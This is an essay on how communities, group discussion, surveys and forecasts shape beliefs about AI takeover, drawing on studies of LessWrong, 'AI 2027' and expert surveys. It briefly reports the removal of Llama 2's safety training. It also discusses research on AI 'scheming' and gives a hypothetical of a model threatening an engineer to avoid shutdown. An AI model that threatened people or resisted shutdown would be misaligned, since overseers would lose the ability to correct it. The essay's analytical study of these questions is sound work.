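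Jagiello and Hills also conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but their evidence for this is weak. Negative statements made up 74% of the total in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food additive chains. The negative share rose reliably along the nuclear chains but not the food additive chains, yet a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. People's own ratings of the danger rose by about 13 points out of 100, with similar increases for both topics.

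People who said they knew more about the topic beforehand passed on less negative messages, and their own ratings of the danger rose less. That might be a reason to give newcomers a balanced account before they join a discussion rather than afterwards. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to learn about the topic, so the knowledgeable people may have differed in other ways.

Neither experiment can show that the later messages were wrong about the danger, since the truth needn't lie halfway between the alarming and the reassuring statements. But people at the end of a chain couldn't tell from the message how much of the alarm came from the original articles and how much had been added by the people who passed it along. Someone who knows "AI 2027" only through friends of friends has the same problem.

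AI systems also change what they retell. In 2025, Jérémy Perez and colleagues published experiments in which language models passed texts from one to the next, and properties such as length and tone drifted along the way. They drifted more when the instructions were more open-ended than when the models only had to rephrase. A reader who gets an AI summary of an AI summary of a takeover scenario therefore can't assume it keeps the original's tone.

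### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups are surprisingly bad at combining what their members know through discussion. In 1985, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate was the best given all the facts. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided up the best candidate's strengths so that each member read about only a few. Each group still had all the facts among its members, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

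The failure occurs partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact known to only one person then has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 76% for a fact known to all four members (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of twelve, a fact that everyone knows has a 99% chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer, and most members of these groups preferred the wrong candidate before the discussion.

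A 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 later studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when the facts supporting it were split among members than when everyone had all the information.

In the reading group, everyone may have read "AI 2027", but only one member has managed safety at a chemical plant and knows how engineers usually catch a dangerous fault. Her knowledge would add more to the discussion than another comment on the scenario, but it is less likely to come up. Stasser and his colleagues later found that groups discussed more unshared facts when members knew who was an expert on what. The reading group could therefore start by asking each member what they know that the others probably don't.

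Groups of AI agents have the same weakness. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tests of this kind and ran them on 15 language models. Single agents with all the information found the right answer about 81% of the time. When the information was divided among several agents, the groups found it only about 30% of the time, because the agents settled too early on what they all already knew. Newer models may do better, but asking several copies of a model the same question does not guarantee that they will use everything they know between them.

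### When other people's guesses help

In some experiments, people see one another's estimates but don't discuss them. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's answers. The students who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective estimates didn't become reliably more accurate.

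If the reading group's estimates of the chance of takeover narrow from 2–40% to 15–20%, its members may feel that they are getting closer to the right answer when they are only agreeing more with one another.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more encouraging result in 2017. They asked 1,360 people, mostly in online networks of 40, to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. After guessing alone, people saw the average guess of those they were connected to and could revise their own guess twice. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. Where one person was connected to everyone else, the average tended to move towards that person's guess, whether or not it was accurate.

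The equal networks improved because people with better initial guesses tended to change them less. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 110, 130 and 180, for an average of 140. Each person then moves towards the average of the other two guesses. The person who guessed 110 moves a tenth of the way, and the others move halfway. The new guesses are 114.5, 137.5 and 150, which average 134.

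If the stubborn person is instead the one who guessed 180, the new guesses are 132.5, 137.5 and 174, and the average rises to 148. So influence helped in these networks because the stubborn people tended to be right.

Exchanging reasons can also make estimates more accurate. In an experiment published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires general knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' initial answers.

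These experiments differ in what people exchanged, who could influence whom, and whether the question had an answer that anyone could check.

| Experiment | What people exchanged | Who influenced whom | Checkable answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schkade and colleagues | Opinions and reasons | Small groups of like-minded people | No | More extreme views |
| Moussaïd and colleagues | Spoken retellings | Each person influenced the next | No | Lost facts, growing share of alarm |
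| Stasser and Titus | Opinions and facts | Groups of four | Yes, by design | Usually the wrong choice when facts were scattered |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers | Everyone in a group of 12 | Yes | Less diversity, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Becker and colleagues, equal networks | Numbers | A few neighbours each | Yes | Better group average |
| Becker and colleagues, one central person | Numbers | Mostly the central person | Yes | Average followed the central person |
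| Navajas and colleagues | Numbers and reasons | Separate groups of five | Yes | Better average across groups |

Exchanging reasons doesn't guarantee a good result, since people did so in both Colorado and Buenos Aires. It helps most when people know different things and mention them. The groups in Buenos Aires also couldn't hear one another, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the rest, and averaging could cancel some of the mistakes. For the same reason, four reading groups that had never met would be more informative than one group four times as large, unless all four had started from the same essay.

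### From jars of sweets to AI takeover

The experiments on what happens to information probably apply best to discussions of AI takeover, because people can forget a caveat or fail to mention a fact whether or not the question has a known answer.

The findings about accuracy are harder to apply. People estimating the sweets in a jar have seen jars before, and those who are good at it may have some idea that they are. Nobody has had the chance to learn whether they are good at predicting an AI takeover. A member of the reading group who refuses to change her estimate may have thought about it more carefully than anyone else, but she may also be stubborn, or have published her number and not want to retract it. In either of the last two cases, the others would move towards her for no good reason, as they do in the example with 180 sweets.

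A group could partly test this by having its members predict things they can check within a year, such as how well the next AI models will do on a particular test. Members would first write down their answers privately, then see the others' answers and revise their own. If those who changed their answers least were usually the most accurate, the group would have some reason to let them influence it on similar questions. It would have less reason to do so on AI takeover, because someone who predicts test scores well may still be bad at predicting a takeover.

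When a question has no right answer, a group can develop a preference that none of its members had at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired up AI agents from populations of 24 to 200 and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The agents settled on a shared name with no central direction. In some populations, they favoured certain names even though individual agents tested alone had shown no preference. These agents were trying to agree, and people estimating a risk ideally shouldn't be. But members of a reading group who like one another, and who will never learn the right answer, may end up trying to agree too.

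## Observing the communities concerned with AI risk

Members of the AI safety community may share an office, a funder and a house for years, whereas people in discussion experiments usually meet strangers and talk for less than an hour. Researchers have studied the community by tracing its institutions, counting its forum posts, mapping who writes papers with whom, and interviewing members. These studies cover real discussions of AI takeover, but the researchers couldn't control who joined those discussions or what anyone heard.

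### How people meet the scenario, and keep meeting it

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published an ethnography of how the AI safety community sustains itself. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that they began by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who did AI safety work. According to a talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they then analysed four activities: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

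Each activity gives people another reason to return to the same scenarios. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds the forums, decides to spend her career reducing risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. By then she has encountered the same scenario in a book, a club, a career plan and safety papers, and these may feel to her like four separate recommendations.

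Many members of these communities had similar training and reading. Ahmed found that most had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that a few books had become a canon. People also posted papers on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on them because the subject felt urgent. A mistake in an early paper could therefore spread to many later ones before anybody outside the community had read it.

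Prizes can attract disagreement, but the sponsor still chooses the question. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probabilities about AI. This was an unusually direct invitation to critics, but it also kept attention on the scenarios the fund had chosen.

People who take part in a community don't always share its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that people wearing effective altruism merchandise would say to her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Some computer science professors took FTX money as they would any other grant. Someone who judged the level of agreement by conference attendance would therefore overestimate it.

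The ethnography gives a plausible account of how a scenario stays in circulation, but it doesn't show that the scenario seems likelier as a result, because Ahmed and colleagues describe practices rather than changes in people's probability estimates. They also chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety reinforces its ideas more than other fields do, such as physics, which has a canon, career advice and prizes too. And they started from the grants of an effective altruist's fund, which made them likelier to find people with ties to effective altruism.

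The ethnography went through an unusual peer review. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Some of the papers had struggled elsewhere because reviewers found them too negative about the AI community or too sweeping. Metcalf said of the futurist ideas behind much AI safety work, "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." So the critics had also created a sympathetic venue for their work, and at least one of them saw little point in arguing with the other side. That doesn't discredit what they reported about grants and reading lists, which anyone can check.

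### What people on LessWrong write about

Another group of researchers collected LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" and classified 884 of them by topic. The posts dated from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year either side of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

After reading a small sample closely, they distinguished two kinds of risk. In posts about abstract risks, the writers reason about future systems. One writer argues that carrying out a randomly chosen plan for achieving some superhumanly ambitious goal would very probably kill everyone. Posts about tangible risks deal with existing systems and the people who might misuse them. In one, the writers report removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model with a single graphics processor and less than $200.

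The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind. They then used a small language model to convert sentences and posts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. A post's score for each kind of risk was

0.7 × (similarity to the closest example) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32)

Suppose a post's closest match among the tangible examples is 0.6 and its average match is 0.3, which gives it a tangible score of 0.51. If its abstract score is 0.46, the classifier labels it tangible. To check the method, three people read 40 posts. Any two of them agreed about 80% of the time before they conferred and settled on a label for each post. The classifier matched 85% of those final labels.

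The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. A more cautious analysis, which dropped unclear posts and placed the rest on a continuous scale, found a shift of 0.41 standard deviations toward the tangible end. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post from the later year would be more tangible than one from the earlier year about 61% of the time.

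The researchers also found a smaller shift after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but that comparison mostly repeats the first, because every post after GPT-4 also came after ChatGPT and most of the posting period before GPT-4 was also before ChatGPT.

This is decent evidence that forum members' attention responds to events. If they had only amplified their favourite scenario, progress in AI should have raised the share of posts about superintelligence, but that share fell. Still, about 60% of posts were abstract, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer posts. The classifier also measures how much attention people give a scenario, not how likely they think it is, so someone could write about stripped-down Llama models all year while becoming more convinced of a takeover.

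The researchers conclude that most authors wrote about both abstract and tangible risks, so the forum hadn't split into camps. They report that 94% of authors did so when every post counts, and 2.3% when only the clearest posts do, but neither figure is much use. The full collection has about 900 posts by 454 authors, an average of two each. Someone with one post can't have written one of each kind, so a figure of 94% would require almost every author to have written exactly two posts, one abstract and one tangible. Perhaps the measure let a single mixed post count as both. The 2.3% figure is uninformative because so few posts are clear enough that hardly any author has two left to compare. Better evidence is that the three readers struggled to label many posts because those posts discussed both kinds of risk.

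Even if every author covered both, that would be evidence only that the forum isn't divided into camps. It could still be closed, because a closed group can discuss many dangers. The classifier had no category for posts arguing that the danger is small, so it couldn't detect a debate as narrow as the one in the Love Canal newspapers. To test whether the forum is closed, someone would need to compare how readers treated its sceptical posts with how they treated equally careful posts that agreed with the majority.

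The forum's moderators check each newcomer's first contribution, and a member's votes count for more as that member collects upvotes. This weighting gives the best judges the most influence if members collect upvotes by being right, but it gives the majority extra influence if they collect them by agreeing with it.

Interviews are better at revealing disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to give their own views without deferring to others. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Not every interview covered the question, so the other eight weren't necessarily undecided. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and several people said the field's mistakes included insularity and too little independent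 thought. But everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample lacked people at either end of the range of views.

One interviewee, Daniel Filan, noticed that recent successes shape what people expect. Not long before, many had thought that the first generally intelligent AI would resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Once language models became impressive, people expected it to resemble those. They may have been right to change their minds, but they would also have done so if they were predicting the future from whatever example came to mind first.

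Over longer periods, whole lines of research come and go. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, grants and publications. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes the more philosophical work on superintelligence, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The exact figures are unreliable because the first percentage rests on only nine events and the list is more complete for recent years, but the direction agrees with the LessWrong study.

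Attention to a subject can also seem to disappear when the subject becomes ordinary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to behave, began partly as safety research. By 2025 it was standard practice across the industry, and the same list's rough count of papers on it had risen to 1,777, from 25 in 2021. A historian who counted only papers labeled as safety research could mistake the method's success for a loss of interest.

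### Who works with whom

Safety researchers and AI ethics researchers often accuse each other of worrying about the wrong thing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups write papers together. They used keywords to work out how far each of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and each author, belonged to safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

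However, 51% of the same authors had mixed records, with work that matched both sets of keywords. This is compatible with 83.1% of collaborations being within a field because that figure seems to allow for only two kinds of author. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own side. For every collaboration between the fields, those percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. The share within a field is then 4.91 out of 5.91, which gives the reported 83.1% without a third group. The calculation must therefore have left out the authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side.

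Each field has specialists who mostly collaborate with each other. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within their own field. At least as many people do work that touches both fields. Just 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the links between the two literatures.

This doesn't show that the specialists ignore each other's ideas, since people read many authors they never write with. Specialists in most subjects probably choose co-authors who share their specialty, and a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would show whether this gap is unusually wide. The study also leaves out preprints and forums, where much of the discussion of takeover happens.

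Peer-reviewed papers can make that discussion look smaller than it is. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common of its eight categories of concern was noise and outliers in data, such as a blurred image that an AI system misidentifies. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the concern closest to takeover, whether an AI system would let people correct it.

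Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, which is true of the research they collected. But they searched for words such as "robust" as well as "safe", so they included work by engineers who may never have considered themselves part of an AI safety community. They also excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A reader could therefore get the impression from their review that hardly anyone discusses takeover, and the opposite impression from LessWrong.

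### Money, friendships and self-publication

Many people in AI safety also depend on the same funders and friends. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the news outlet Transformer reports that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Researchers, funders and company employees work in a few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends, housemates or couples. A researcher who publicly attacks a popular idea may be criticising both a friend's work and a future grant-maker's judgement.

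Some people say they have felt that pressure. Two researchers who criticised the methods used to study existential risk wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disagreements about the work, including whether to publish it and whether it would cost them funding. They said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. One reply pointed out that people often went from saying the fears could be justified to assuming they were. But even an unfounded fear could keep someone quiet, and nobody can count the criticisms people decided not to write.

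Funding may now be less concentrated than Transformer's account suggests. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The *Genealogy* also gives some reason to doubt that grants alone determine researchers' interests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. Papers on the subject rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but the *Genealogy* records only about $1 million in grants for it. That total excludes what AI companies spend on their own researchers, so Hendrycks could still be right about Anthropic.

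Insularity can waste effort even when the shared idea is good. Some language-processing researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignored the established conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. A reviewer from outside the group could have told the newcomers that these methods already existed.

A more serious charge concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers had reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into sentences. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, he found that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompting. The researchers had badly wanted to talk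 to an animal, and had read too much into the apes' behavior.

Summerfield and colleagues warned that worried researchers "may be naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors, all from a close community that expected AGI soon, had written most of the papers on scheming. Summerfield and colleagues wanted more careful experiments because they took the danger seriously.

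Shared authorship is a reason to check the results, usually with a control, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Suppose a model threatens an engineer in 20 of 100 trials after learning that he plans to shut it down. If it also threatens him in 18 of 100 trials in which nobody mentions a shutdown, self-preservation can't be the main explanation. Such tests are much easier to repeat than raising another chimpanzee, provided outsiders can still get access to the model. Summerfield and colleagues also wrote before the Hugging Face hack, which affected a real company outside any staged test.

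Researchers have several replies to the general charge of insularity. One is that academic publishing is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Another is that peer review in computer science works badly. Reviewing is unpaid and tedious, and some reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it for them. Researchers can also fairly say that academics ignored them first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe".

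These were good reasons to start somewhere else, but they are weaker reasons to stay there. Working quickly doesn't rule out outside criticism, since a researcher can post a result today and ask a hostile expert to examine it next week. Universities also neglect the subject less than they did. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" there. When Krueger asked researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer, unrelated to slow journals, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

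Company pressure can instead attenuate claims about AI's downsides. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that these claims faced a much higher bar for publication than claims about how good AI would be. If that is typical, outsiders who read only what the companies publish will see too little about the downsides, while people who read only the forums may see too little about the benefits.

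### "AI 2027" and its date

"AI 2027" is an example of a scenario that spread from this community to the public. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent before the year ends. Many readers took the title as a forecast of when this would happen.

When the scenario *AI 2027* came out, none of its authors had 2027 as their median for AGI, the date by which they thought there was an even chance of it arriving. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. His was 2027 until January 2025, but he had moved it to 2028 by February, two months before publication. His co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

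The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but the most likely year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and the rest spread over later years. No other year has a higher probability than 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A story can show AGI arriving in only one year, so its readers don't see how probable the forecaster considers the others.

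Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, a very large audience for a document of this kind. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the document. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. So at least one powerful reader finished it thinking about the race with China as well as an AI takeover.

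Some readers had a better reason to take "AI 2027" seriously than the quality of its story. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the forecast's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. That is impressive, though the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027". People also singled out this one success afterwards, and would probably have forgotten a similar forecast that failed.

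The most detailed criticism of the model behind the dates came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The model tracked the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the model predicts that within five years AI systems will be able to do infinitely long tasks.

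The starting point also matters surprisingly little in such a model. An AI system that can do one-hour tasks needs seven doublings to reach 128-hour tasks, which takes 31 months. A system that can do only one-minute tasks needs about 13 doublings, which takes 45 months. Starting with tasks one-sixtieth as long therefore delays the result by just over a year, whereas it would delay it by three years if every doubling took six months. The critic argued that there was too little evidence for this kind of curve, and that the complicated simulations made the forecast look more rigorous than it was.

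The authors corrected mistakes in the model. By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median to 2033, citing those corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November he had moved it to 2035. Kokotajlo had moved his to the end of 2029 by August. This looks more like learning than stubbornness, since they said what had changed their minds.

The press then misreported the revisions. The *Guardian* wrote that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made substantial errors. Some had presented the results of a model that used Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. The group also objected to comparing the year in the title *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's new median, but conceded that it hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently. Comparing the title with his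 August median would suggest that his forecast had moved by almost three years, when it had moved by less than two.

People can check a detailed scenario against events more easily than a vague warning. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the things they could measure had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of the story would take about three. They were grading their own work, but the predictions are public and anyone else can grade them.

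Their later revisions went the other way. AI Futures Project published an update in April 2026 subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. By then they had also written a joint statement with some of their critics. None of this settles whether the scenario is right, and 2027 hasn't begun yet.

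The scenario became famous in 2025 while its authors were becoming less confident that AGI would come so soon. Nobody knows whether its readers' estimates changed, because nobody asked the same readers before and after.

### Influence, selection or the same evidence

A community's views may shift because its members influence one another, because different people have joined, or because its members have all seen the same thing. In the last case, they are like people on a street who open their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are copying one another. Researchers often can't tell these explanations apart by observation alone.

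The shift on LessWrong after ChatGPT fits all three explanations. Everyone could try ChatGPT, so its release may have persuaded each author separately to write about existing systems. A few prominent members may have changed topics first and led others to follow. Or newcomers may have written more about tangible risks than established authors did. For example, if established authors kept writing 28.5% of their posts about tangible risks, and newcomers wrote half of all posts after ChatGPT, with 50.5% of them about tangible risks, the overall share would be 39.5%. That matches what the researchers found, without any established author having changed.

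In 2011, the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that observational data on who knows whom generally can't separate friends' influence on each other from the tendency of similar people to become friends. Two safety researchers who write a paper together may have come to agree through the work, or they may have chosen to collaborate because they already agreed. Controlling for age, education and job helps only if those are the traits that brought them together.

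Tracking individuals over time would help more. Researchers could ask people for their estimates when they first read a forum and every few months afterward, even if they leave. They could put the same questions to similar people who follow AI news but have never joined. If both groups changed their estimates by the same amount after ChatGPT's release, the news would be the most likely explanation. If only the forum's readers changed theirs, the forum's influence would be a more plausible explanation, though people who choose to join a forum may also react differently to news. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose at random whom to invite.

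## Surveys and scored forecasts across groups

Nobody has randomly assigned people to join or avoid the AI safety community, but researchers have asked several groups similar questions about AI. If people with access to the same evidence give very different answers depending on their group, something besides the evidence is probably involved. Surveys alone can't show which group is closer to the truth, but researchers have begun to score forecasts whose dates have passed.

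### What AI researchers say

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, with ties to the AI safety community. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

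The mean is three times the median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers. If ten people answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, their median would also be 5%, but their mean would be 16.4%. People can therefore make researchers sound calm by quoting the median or alarmed by quoting the mean. Many researchers fit neither description. Grace and her co-authors found that 48% of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

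The other respondents each got one of two variations on the question, chosen at random. One asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the other about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was also 5% for the 100-year version, but 10% for the version about control. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this looks like the conjunction fallacy again.

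The newest edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median on the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, which can make the median jump. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% or less and the other 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 move to 10%, the median doubles.

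Wording had a much larger effect on the answers about timing. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the survey's designers aren't sure why the dates are 56 years apart. If researchers' answers about their own subject depend this much on wording, their answers about extinction probably aren't precise either.

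AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey in 2023 and again in 2024. The response rates were 15% and 10%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

AI Impacts has fairly good answers to the concern that its survey attracted an unrepresentative group. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who started answering finished, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic didn't produce that figure. AI Impacts can't as easily rule out that people who consider all such speculation silly ignored the invitation. In 2024, it asked nonparticipants why they hadn't taken part,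 but only 12 replied.

A researcher can give a danger a 10% chance without thinking about it much. In the 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, but only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. So takeover doesn't seem to be a leading concern for most researchers, but many still don't consider it very unlikely. That is some evidence against the idea that only people who constantly discuss the scenario take it seriously. It is weaker evidence that 5% or 10% is right, since someone who has barely considered a question may write "5%" to mean "I can't rule it out".

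Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In a December 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI progress were faster over the next five years, and another 34% said slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't establish whether opinion has shifted.

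### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy on questions it could check within a few years. On questions it could not check until as late as 2100, it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

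The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Superforecasters gave a median chance of about 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and AI experts gave about 12%.

Group membership clearly predicted people's answers, and not only about AI. Experts gave extinction from any cause a 6% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. The experts may have known more about the dangers they studied. They may also have chosen to study those dangers because they were already worried, and the same kind of selection can make a forum unanimous. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament compared two communities as well as two kinds of skill.

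Superforecasters also have more practice with small probabilities than most people. In another study by the tournament's researchers, some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

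AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Nobody appears to have replicated the effect yet, either. But if it is real, some of the difference between groups comes from how people turn a vague feeling into a number.

These are the medians from the tournament, the AI Impacts surveys, the Harvard audience, and a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk.

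| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
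| Audience at Soares's Harvard talk, on arrival | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if development is largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The estimates are higher in groups that select more strongly for people who are already worried. The higher estimates are also more recent and cover broader outcomes, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from selection. Only the first two rows compare people who answered the same question at the same time.

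People within a group disagree more than the groups do with each other. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The odds at 25% are 33 times the odds at 1%, while the odds given by the tournament's AI experts were only about eight times those given by its superforecasters. Knowing that someone is an AI researcher therefore helps fairly little in predicting their estimate.

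*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their median was also 10%. The paper acknowledges that the models probably learned the figure from text that included the expert surveys, so treating their agreement as confirmation would count the researchers' estimates twice.

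### Familiarity and deference

People worried about AI risk sometimes say that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

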